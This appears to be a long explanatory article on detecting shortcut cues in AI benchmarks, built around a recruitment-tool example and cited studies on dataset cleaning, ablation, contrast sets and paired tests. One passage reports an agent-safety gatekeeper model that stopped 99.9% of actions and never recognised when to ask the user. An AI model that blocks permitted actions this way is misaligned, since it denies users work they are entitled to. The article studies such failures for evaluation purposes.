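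Namjoo and colleagues also cleaned TruthfulQA. Their procedure finds the question whose two answers most reinforce the overall pattern, removes it, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any question that doesn't raise the AUROC above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 questions and lowered the baseline's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Refitting after each removal is necessary because deletions can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if a developer deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two classes. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked all the questions only once and removed them in that order, they couldn't get the AUROC below 0.583.

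Cleaning reduced coverage of some topics, leaving only one of ten questions on politics but all six on misinformation. The cleaned set ranked 14 language models in roughly the same order as the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order).

In the final experiment, Namjoo and colleagues tested whether systems learn the cue. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models to separate true from false answers, once with the full dataset and once with the cleaned one. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions where the false answers, instead of the true ones, were longer and contained the negations and hedges. On a question about juice cleanses, for example, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer 26.7% of the time after training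 on the full dataset and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with cleaning. On 131 questions with naturally written answers, cleaning made no significant difference to any of them. This is good evidence that several classifiers had learned the cue, although the Llama classifier still did worse than guessing after cleaning, so something else was also misleading it. Language models wrote the test questions, and the researchers checked each one against sources.

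### Internal readouts that beat the baselines

Some systems do keep a clear margin over simpler ones. In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues asked whether a language model's activations show what a user's request calls for: outside information, some processing, or an action that changes something, such as a booking. As Shi did for moral questions, they trained readouts on activations, here recorded before the model began its reply. They counted a request as correct only if all three labels were right.

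On 920 test requests, the readout from Llama 3.1 8B got 94.0% right, and the best of three text-only baselines, which used sequences of words and letters, got 86.0%. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests the model must look up live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On these, the readout got 60.5% right and the best baseline 38.6%, so the margin grew from 8 points to 22. Readouts from three other models gave similar results.

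The readout's lead over the baselines grew when the wording was misleading. This is better evidence than the 8-point lead alone, because a readout that only picked up the same words would have fallen as far as the baselines did. But the readout still lost a third of its accuracy, so wording affected it too. The study also does not show whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four examples and asked it to label the 920 requests itself, it got 68.0% right, 18 points below the best baseline, which had 1,600 training examples.

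Their method for paired intervals is worth copying. When several requests describe the same scenario, they resample whole scenarios. The recruitment company could likewise resample applicants instead of applications.

### Searching for cues that nobody has listed

The six-feature audit finds only cues that its designers thought of, while a half-input model can learn any pattern in the text it receives. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use such a model to audit tests of visual understanding. They divide a test into five parts, train a language model on the questions and answers from four parts, without the images or videos, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has served as the test. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7.

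The score before training shows how much the model could answer from general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, and the rise after training shows how much it learned from patterns in the test. The two can differ a lot. On MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, training did not raise the score, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images.

Researchers have to identify the patterns that let a simpler system score well. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the answers to counting questions were "2". In another test, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that asked about them. Brown and colleagues trained a simpler model on hand-written features and measured how much each one contributed. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of the contribution came from the typical size of that kind of object.

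Developers with pooled data can also try to predict the source of each case, as Fomin did for prompts and Zech and colleagues did for X-rays. If a classifier can tell from a CV which of two agencies it came from, and 80% of applicants qualify at one agency but 20% at the other, a tool that predicts who qualifies can be right 80% of the time just by recognising the agency.

Comparing subgroups can expose a rule that an overall figure hides. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, tested models that decide whether a web agent may carry out an action, should ask the user first or must stop. One model let through only 0.08% of the unsafe actions, largely by blocking. When the researchers broke the results down by the correct answer, they found that the model had stopped 99.9% of the actions it should have stopped but had never recognised a case where it should ask.

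A developer can also inspect which parts of the input, or which internal features, seem to drive an answer, but these explanations are unreliable. Feng and colleagues point out that many of them approximate a complex model with a simpler one, so the two must sometimes disagree, possibly on the unusual inputs that matter most. Removing the 14 features that looked suspicious in Fomin's classifier hardly changed its AUROC. An explanation is better used as a lead to check by experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

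### What a baseline can't settle

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a failed baseline doesn't show that a test is free of shortcuts. To demonstrate this, they planted a shortcut in SNLI by adding one code word to each sentence of a pair, so that the two words together gave the label. If the first sentence had word A, for instance, word B in the second meant "implied", word D meant "might be true" and word F meant "contradicted". Neither code word predicts the label alone, but a model given both can score 100% without using anything else in the sentences.

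They then found a natural case in SNLI. A model given only the second sentence of each pair labelled 70.1% of the test set correctly. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so with one extra word the model solved 15% of the cases it had failed before. In one of them, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model answered "contradicted", apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras.

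The recruitment tool could have the same kind of shortcut. It might output "meets" whenever the CV and the requirement share a word such as "forklift", and so pass an applicant who only worked alongside forklift operators. Testing the CV or the requirement alone would not reveal this. The company could add a baseline that gets the number of shared words, but shortcuts that combine other features of the two texts would remain. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible shortcut, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

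A successful baseline still doesn't show that the system under test uses the shortcut. Brown and colleagues say their method "audits the data, not a model". In the worked example, the CV-only model scored 92%, so even a perfect tool would have beaten it by only 8 points. A tool that compared every certificate with the requirement but misread some scanned CVs could easily have beaten it by only two.

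Still, systems often learn the cues in their training data. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A small margin is therefore a good reason to suspect the recruitment tool, but the company has to experiment on the tool itself to learn whether it relies on the word "certified".

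## What happens to the answers when the deciding words are removed?

Lexical ablation is one way to experiment on the recruitment tool itself. A tester deletes, masks, shuffles or replaces chosen words in the applications and measures how the tool's answers change. This tests the tool exactly as the company sells it, whereas the CV-only baseline is a separate model.

### Running the test on the recruitment tool

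The company starts by marking the words that decide the answer, which here are in the requirement and in the CV lines that name the applicant's certificates. It then writes down how the answers should change if the tool works as the brochure promises. Without the requirement, the tool should decline to answer or do little better than guessing. Without the certificate lines, it should find hardly anyone qualified. The company has to record these expectations before the test, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards.

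*LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of language models that classify people's personality from text, masks words with an underscore because deleting them leaves odd word sequences and replacing them with unrelated words introduces new associations. Shuffling keeps every word and destroys only the order, so it tests whether a system relies on word order or just on vocabulary.

The test also needs a control. Any gap in an application might affect the tool's answer, so the company also masks the same number of words in a passage irrelevant to the answer, such as the applicant's hobbies, and compares the effects.

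Accuracy alone can hide the effect of removing information. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of cases that go from right to wrong and $p_{01}$ the share that go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by $p_{10} - p_{01}$, but the share of cases that switch between right and wrong is $p_{10} + p_{01}$. In *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, removing the images from the questions changed 16.3% of outcomes, yet the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

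Suppose the company masks its 1,000 held-out applications in three ways and gets these counts.

| Masked words | Right answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | – | – | – |
| Hobbies (control) | 934 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Requirement | 915 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Certificate lines in the CV | 560 | 410 | 30 | 440 |

Without the requirement, the tool is still right 91.5% of the time, far better than guessing and close to the CV-only model's 92%. Only 45 answers changed, and the control suggests that damage alone would change about 14. The other 955 answers on the masked applications must have come from something other than the requirement. Sadhu and colleagues removed the rule from the input of compliance detectors for the same reason. Masking can't rule out that the tool applies the requirement when it has one and falls back on the CV when it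 doesn't. Replacing the requirement with one for another trade is a better test, because the tool then has a requirement to apply.

The tool lost 380 right answers when the certificate lines were masked, as the company expected. This shows that the tool used those lines, but not that it used them correctly. A tool that only searched for the word "certified" would also lose right answers, because the mask covers that word too, but it would accept a certified welder for a forklift job.

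### Court decisions without the names of the answers

Models with nearly identical scores can react very differently when the deciding words are masked. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) asked nine language models to classify decisions from national court registries, for example by type of court or form of document. The text often contains the answer. For instance, a Polish judgment has the heading "WYROK" ("judgment"). A keyword search alone identified the form of Dutch documents with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer.

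Ovcharov then replaced the names of the possible answers, in all their grammatical forms, with a neutral placeholder. This took an average of six to ten replacements per document. In the Dutch task, the mask also had to cover a court code inside each case number. To check the mask, Ovcharov ran the keyword search again, and its score on the Dutch task fell to 51.2%.

When the deciding words were masked, accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of nine models and six tasks. On the Dutch task, all nine models scored at least 99% on the intact text. With the names masked, one fell to 52% and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 points, but Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1.

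A heading is a good way to identify a document, so a score that depends on it can show that a system sorts court documents, but it is poor evidence that the system understands law. Sonnet 5's steady score when the names were masked shows only that it can do without them. It may have recognised the legal content, or it may have used standard phrases that the mask left in place.

### Sentences in the wrong order

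Some of the best-known ablation experiments shuffled words instead of hiding them. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested classifiers based on BERT and two similar models on GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks. They kept only examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, balanced the two possible labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and a classifier that needed the word order should have fallen to 50%. They measured sensitivity to word order as

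$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling and $b$ is the accuracy of guessing, here 50.

On a task about whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.69%, so the sensitivity $s$ was 0.99. On the other five two-label tasks, between 75% and 90% of the answers stayed the same. Sensitivity was lowest, at 0.21, on a task about whether a passage answers a question.

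How worrying these results are depends on the task. One task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and "thrilling" is a good sign wherever it stands in the sentence. Most of those answers never depended on word order, so it's no surprise that 84% of them stayed the same. It is more worrying that 83% stayed the same when the task was to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, even though the words of one question had been scrambled into nonsense. The classifiers also rarely changed their answers when Pham and colleagues swapped just two nouns, which often changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact.

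Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on natural language inference. They reasoned beforehand that a model should always answer "neutral" if it treats shuffled sentences as meaningless, and should spread its answers evenly over the three labels if it tries and fails to make sense of them. They made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair, in which no word kept its original position.

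For 98.7% of the pairs in MNLI, the model RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffled version correctly. This headline figure sounds worse than it is, because random guessing would almost certainly produce the right label at least once in 100 tries. The results for pairs that RoBERTa had originally labelled correctly are more informative. On average, 70.7% of their shuffled versions still got the right label, about twice what guessing would give.

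Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two human experts, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because the researchers had picked shuffled versions that it labelled correctly, so the comparison favours the model. Still, the experts' scores show that the pairs were hard for people, which suggests that RoBERTa used something other than the meaning of the sentences.

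Shuffling words has turned out to be a mild form of ablation. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer from written reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. They still reached about 62% to 90% accuracy when the words of the reasoning were in random order, but at most 2.67% when those words were replaced by random ones. Most of the information was evidently in the words themselves, so a system can stay accurate on shuffled text and still depend on its content. For the recruitment tool, masking the requirement is the more useful test.

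### Medical questions without the picture

The same method works on images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models medical questions from the journals NEJM and JAMA, with and without the accompanying images. GPT-5's score fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the NEJM questions, and from 86.59% to 82.91% on the JAMA questions. These small falls don't prove much, because the written description of a patient can legitimately be enough for a diagnosis. A question that nobody could answer without the image makes a very clear test.

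Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said require the image. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.28% | 37.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.42% | 37.14% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.71% | 37.71% |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly (38%), where guessing would have given about 35 (20%). The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 31% to 45%, well above chance. The models did use the images, since their scores rose by 24 to 30 points with them, but some of their correct answers came from something else.

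In a second ablation, Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, still without the image, and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%. It had apparently been relying on which options tend to occur together, or on published questions it had memorized.

Newer models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six visual benchmarks, three of them medical. They left out the images without telling the models, which kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On 200 other questions without images, the models they tested described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt.

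The 70% to 80% is a ratio of two scores, uncorrected for guessing. On a yes/no test, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy, and one of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions. Scores on single benchmarks are easier to interpret. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with up to five options, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Guessing would give about 20%, so more than half of its accuracy above chance didn't depend on the images.

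When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they didn't mention that the image was missing. A tester who always tells a system that evidence is missing may therefore underestimate how well it can score without that evidence.

### Hiding part of an X-ray

Removing only the relevant part of an image is a more precise test than removing the whole image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, took 452 cases in which a radiologist had marked the region showing a particular condition. They blacked out that region and asked the models whether the condition was present. As a control, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, either at a matching position in the chest (usually the mirror image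 on the other side) or in a far corner. The table gives the share of each system's correct answers that changed.

| System | Marked region | Matching position | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the controls, Qwen3-VL-32B would seem to rely on the marked region for about a sixth of its correct answers, but most of that effect also occurred when the black rectangle was in the matching position. LLaVA-Med-7B never changed an answer because it answered "yes" to every question. The condition was present in all 452 cases, so accuracy on this set alone would have made it look perfect.

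The low figures for the other systems don't mean that they ignored the X-rays. When two radiologists read 100 of these cases with the same region covered, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. Signs of a disease often extend beyond the marked region, and the marks themselves can be inaccurate. When two radiologists rated a sample of 120 marked regions, one judged only 58 accurate and the other only 47. A tester needs a human comparison like this, or at least a good estimate of how much evidence remains, before calling a small change a failure.

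### Objections to ablation

A common objection is that damaged inputs are unlike the system's training data. A CV full of underscores might confuse a tool that reads ordinary CVs well, and Lotfinia and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. The control mask measures part of the effect. Another remedy is to train new models on the damaged inputs. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) used this method after an ablation that removed cues such as the signer's face, and found that unfamiliar inputs did not account for the earlier results. But retraining produces a different model, so it can't replace a test of the tool being sold. Unfamiliar inputs might also explain why a tool's answers changed, but not why it kept giving the same right answers after the requirement was removed.

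Redundancy is a more serious problem when interpreting unchanged scores. If a CV lists the forklift certificate under "Qualifications" and again in the job history, masking one mention leaves the other, and a tool that reads carefully will still answer correctly. The company should mask every mention and check the result with a keyword search, as Ovcharov did.

An evaluation can also remove sources of information in different combinations. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) tests models on the answer options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, and all three together. In *ModaLens* (2026), a system answered questions about chest X-rays using both the X-ray and the radiologist's written report. Removing the X-ray lowered its accuracy only from 93.1% to 91.3%, which might just mean that the report repeats what the X-ray shows. But with the X-ray and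 no report, accuracy was 77.3%, below the 84.6% the system would get by always giving the most common answer. The system's good score therefore came from the report.

Scoring is also a problem, because declining to answer is often the right response when an input is missing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without images, far below guessing, because it frequently refused to answer. Lotfinia and colleagues leave non-answers out of their main accuracy figures and report them separately. Counting non-answers as wrong would have lowered the accuracy of a text-only model they used for comparison from 55.3% to 49.8%.

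Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a condition was present when it received no image. Shown a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, it often replied that it couldn't answer because there was no chest. When it did answer such a question about the cat or an image of random noise, it always said "no", as did the other two multimodal models that used the X-rays. Those answers were right whenever the patient didn't have the condition, so accuracy after removal partly depended on a model's default answer and the proportion of patients who had the condition. The company should report right, wrong and declined answers separately for each kind of mask. The recruitment tool's best possible result would be to reply "no requirement given" to all 1,000 masked applications, which would give it an accuracy of zero.

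Even that result has a weakness, because developers can train for it. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as unsure as possible about shuffled sentences. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal sentences stayed at about 91%. The models in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) learned to label shuffled text as invalid. Such training is useful, since a system should detect input that makes no sense. But the recruitment company could similarly train its tool to reject applications without a requirement, and the tool might still search for "certified" in all the others.

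## Does the answer change when only the deciding fact changes?

A paired control tests this with complete, ordinary inputs instead of damaged ones. The tester gives the recruitment tool two applications that differ in one respect and compares the answers. In some pairs the deciding fact changes, so the answer should change. For example, the same forklift driver's CV meets the requirement "certified forklift operator" but not "certified welder". In other pairs only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the applicant's hobbies or the use of "licensed" instead of "certified", so the answer should stay the same. Chen and Xiao tested language models this way by presenting the same qualifications differently.

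The company needs both kinds of pair, because a tool that always outputs "meets" will look perfectly steady when only the hobbies change.

### Two requirements and two CVs

The simplest crossed design combines two requirements with two CVs.

| Requirement | CV of a certified forklift operator | CV of a certified welder |
|---|---|---|
| Certified forklift operator | meets | does not meet |
| Certified welder | does not meet | meets |

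Each CV meets one requirement and fails the other, so the CV alone doesn't predict the answer. Neither does the requirement alone. A tool that reads only the CV gives the forklift operator the same answer under both requirements, so it gets two of the four cases right and never both cases in a pair. The shortcut tool, which was 95% accurate on the agency's own records, answers "meets" in all four cases and scores 50%.

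Guessing also scores 50%, but a guesser gets both members of a pair right a quarter of the time (½ × ½). No tool that ignores the requirement can beat that on average. Suppose its answers vary from run to run, and it outputs "meets" for a given CV with probability $q$ whatever the requirement. It is right about the matching requirement with probability $q$ and about the other one with probability $1-q$, so

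$$P(\text{both right}) = q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If the company tests 200 pairs and the tool gets both answers right in 180 of them, neither chance nor any rule that uses only the CV can explain the result.

Scoring the answers one by one would hide much of this. Suppose the company tests 100 CVs with two requirements each, and 150 of the 200 answers are right. The accuracy is 75%, but the tool may have got both answers right for only 50 CVs and given the same answer twice for the other 50, as it would if it applied the requirement to drivers and ignored it for nurses. In general, if the share of right answers is $a$, the share of pairs with both answers right can be anywhere from $2a-1$ to $a$.

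With more trades, the company has to choose which combinations to use. Twenty requirements and twenty CVs give 400 combinations, but if each applicant holds one certificate, the CV meets the requirement in only 20. A tool that always output "does not meet" would then be right 95% of the time. Pairing each CV with one requirement it meets and one it doesn't would lower that to 50%.

Even with the crossed design, a system could get all four cases in the table right by matching a shared word such as "forklift". To catch this shortcut, the company has to add a CV from someone who only worked alongside forklift operators.

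### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words with different meanings that differ by one sound, to show which sounds matter. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, applied a similar idea to a test of reasoning. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and the system has to pick the one that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

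The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. But the word "not" helped predict some answers. In 64% of the items, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and picking that assumption was right 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, its best run still reached 71%.

The makers of the test wrote each wrong assumption to support the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could add a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. In the enlarged test, every word in the assumptions occurs as often in right answers as in wrong ones. After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on this test, and its best run scored 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for the models they trained, though different training data might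 have taught BERT more.

They also report that BERT beat chance again when they trained it on mirrored items. They attribute this to word patterns that span the claim and the assumption, the same weakness as with the shared word "forklift".

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. When trained on both versions, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revised reviews. BERT's accuracy dropped less on the revised reviews, but on natural language inference it dropped by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the first sentence of each pair.

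Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts do this for ten existing tests. The experts made one or more small changes to a test item that usually altered the right answer. The item and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. The table shows the five tests that use plain accuracy.

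| Test | Task | Original items | Changed items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a view support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a text | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

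The last column can't be compared across rows because the sets differ in size. Guessing would get a quarter of the IMDb sets entirely right, since each has two members, but fewer than 2% of the BoolQ sets, which have about six.

The changed items might simply be harder. To check this, Gardner and colleagues had team members who hadn't written the items answer at least 100 from each of four tests, in both original and changed form. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points after the change. On IMDb, people scored 94.3% on the original items and 93.9% on the changed ones, while BERT lost 9.6 points, so difficulty doesn't explain BERT's fall there.

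Their most striking result came from testing whether a parser could tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both sentences in such pairs right only 17.3% of the time, while guessing between two options would get both right 25% of the time. It had evidently settled on one reading for each combination of words, whatever followed "with". A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

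Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A model that fails has drawn the line between answers in the wrong place, but one that passes has been tested only on the variants that someone thought to write. Also in 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing how language software behaves instead of measuring only its accuracy.

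### Any edit can move the answer

Testers often change one fact in a prompt to see whether it affects the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this test needs a baseline, because language models also change their answers after edits that preserve the meaning. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions.

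The method first measures what share of the text the targeted edit changes. A language model then paraphrases the original, changing about the same share of the text but keeping the meaning. Finally, a statistical test compares the effects of the targeted edit and the paraphrase. Matching the size matters because larger paraphrases have larger effects. For example, when the question was whether a patient can manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

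Yang and colleagues used this method to revisit an earlier study that had reported that a patient's gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant, and none of those involved gender. All five were for exclamations and other colourful language on the smaller model.

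A method this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked it on an easy case. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far more than after a paraphrase. The method also detected a small bias. When they changed a professional biography from male to female, Qwen3-32B's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" fell to about 60% of their previous value. The final answer rarely changed, because the model usually favored one answer strongly.

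A null result is weaker evidence than a detection. Some paraphrases may alter the meaning slightly, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to be detected, and the main medical dataset had only 100 patient descriptions. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as "indistinguishable from a paraphrase", not as proof that gender has no effect.

For the recruitment tool, the baseline matters most when the expected answer stays the same. Suppose the company changes the first name on 1,000 CVs from a man's to a woman's and 60 answers change. If 52 answers change after an equally small edit to the hobbies, the extra eight could easily be due to chance. The direction of the changes still matters. If 50 of the 60 went from "meets" to "does not meet" while the changes after the hobby edit split evenly, the tool probably treats women worse. Pairs in which the requirement changes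 are less affected by this noise, because an unstable tool will lose as many right answers as it gains.

### Questions whose wording gives nothing away

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlipAct, a test in which each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and the system must decide whether using the tool is wise. Many of the questions use a crossed design. For example, one group of four questions pairs a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with both a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. The humidifier helps the dry room and harms the wet one, and the dehumidifier does the opposite.

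A rule, not a person, computes each answer. It places the state of the room at a whole number $v$, with 0 as normal, and treats the tool as a move of $m$ steps up or down. The benefit of using the tool is how much closer the room gets to normal:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + m|.$$

The answer is "Yes" if $\Delta U$ is above zero. The very dry room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, so $\Delta U = 2 - 0 = 2$ and the answer is "Yes". The dangerously wet room is at 3 and the humidifier raises it to 5, so $\Delta U = 3 - 5 = -2$ and the answer is "No".

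Of the 1,880 questions in the main set, half have the answer "Yes" and 840 belong to complete groups of four. Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of some questions and tested it on others about tools it had not seen. Its AUROC was 0.498, within the range of 0.485 to 0.524 it reached with randomly shuffled answers, so the individual words don't predict the answer. But the classifier adds up a separate weight for each word, so it can't represent a combination such as "humidifier" with "dry". The test is meant to measure knowledge of such combinations, but a system could also have memorised them as phrases.

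An accuracy figure alone can hide different faults. Qwen3-0.6B answered "Yes" to every question and scored 50%. Qwen3-14B scored 62% but tended not to recommend any tool. It was right on 87% of the questions with the answer "No" and only about 37% of those with the answer "Yes". Most of the 44 models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on.

Language models did supply one part, the description of what each tool does. Dong and colleagues had a model from another developer redo a sample of 150 of these descriptions. The two versions agreed on the physical property each tool affects in 92% of cases and on the exact strength in 67%, and the strengths never differed by more than one step. Altering the descriptions at that rate of disagreement barely changed the ranking of the models.

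### Constraints that nobody states

In February 2026 people on social media shared a question about whether someone who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even the right answer is ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safe recommendation. The two explanations predict different answers only if the constraint is removed, for example if the person wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the better choice.

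Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, in which an edit of a few words at most (a couch becomes a lamp) removes an unstated constraint and reverses the choice that people prefer. Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, and $p_R$ the share that still behave as if it applied after the edit. They score a model by its selectivity,

$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

which is 1 for a model that always adapts and 0 for one that ignores the constraint, including one that always says "drive". The table shows five of the ten models they tested in July 2026, each answering every question seven times.

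| System | Right when the constraint applies | Right when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 90.2% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the questions with a constraint, but fourth on selectivity. All ten did worse when the constraint was absent, so a test of only the questions with a constraint would have overstated every model's performance. The human figures are probably too high, because the same raters' judgments were used to decide which pairs to keep.

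GPT-5.4's average accuracy over the two columns is about 80%, but when scored by pair, its usual answer was right for both versions in only 63 of the 100 pairs. In 29 pairs it respected the constraint both times, and in the other eight it ignored the constraint both times.

Li and colleagues also included a neutral edit, as Yang and colleagues recommend, by adding an irrelevant clause to each question, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover. This changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the models' answers on these pairs weren't just reactions to extra text.

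Comparing pairs also showed that some apparent improvements weren't real. In an earlier, looser set of 500 questions, Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering. The share of questions it got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but it fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions with a constraint, so the whole gain came from the other questions. On the 100 pairs, they tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a significant gain in selectivity, of 0.04.

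Grading can also go wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers and told it which constraint each pair was about. When the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without that information, its verdicts matched the actual choices every time. A company that uses a language model to grade its paired tests should give it only the question, the correct answer and the system's response.

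### Cost, and disagreement over what is minimal

Good pairs take a modest amount of skilled work. Gardner and colleagues' experts usually needed one to three minutes per item, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, but about 15 minutes for each sentence in the grammar test. Kaushik and colleagues paid $10,778 for their film reviews and sentence pairs, and workers spent about five minutes on each review. Li and colleagues paid 22 trained annotators $35 an hour and needed 141 candidate pairs to get 100 usable ones.

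People also disagree about which change is smallest. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two online workers with the same instructions, and the places the two edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, with 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. Gardner and colleagues rely on experts' judgment instead of defining a distance between texts. Li and colleagues require the two versions to differ by at most two words in length and share at least 80% of their characters, and two auditors must agree that only the intended fact has changed. Only four of 100 rewrites from their earlier set would have met the two numerical limits.

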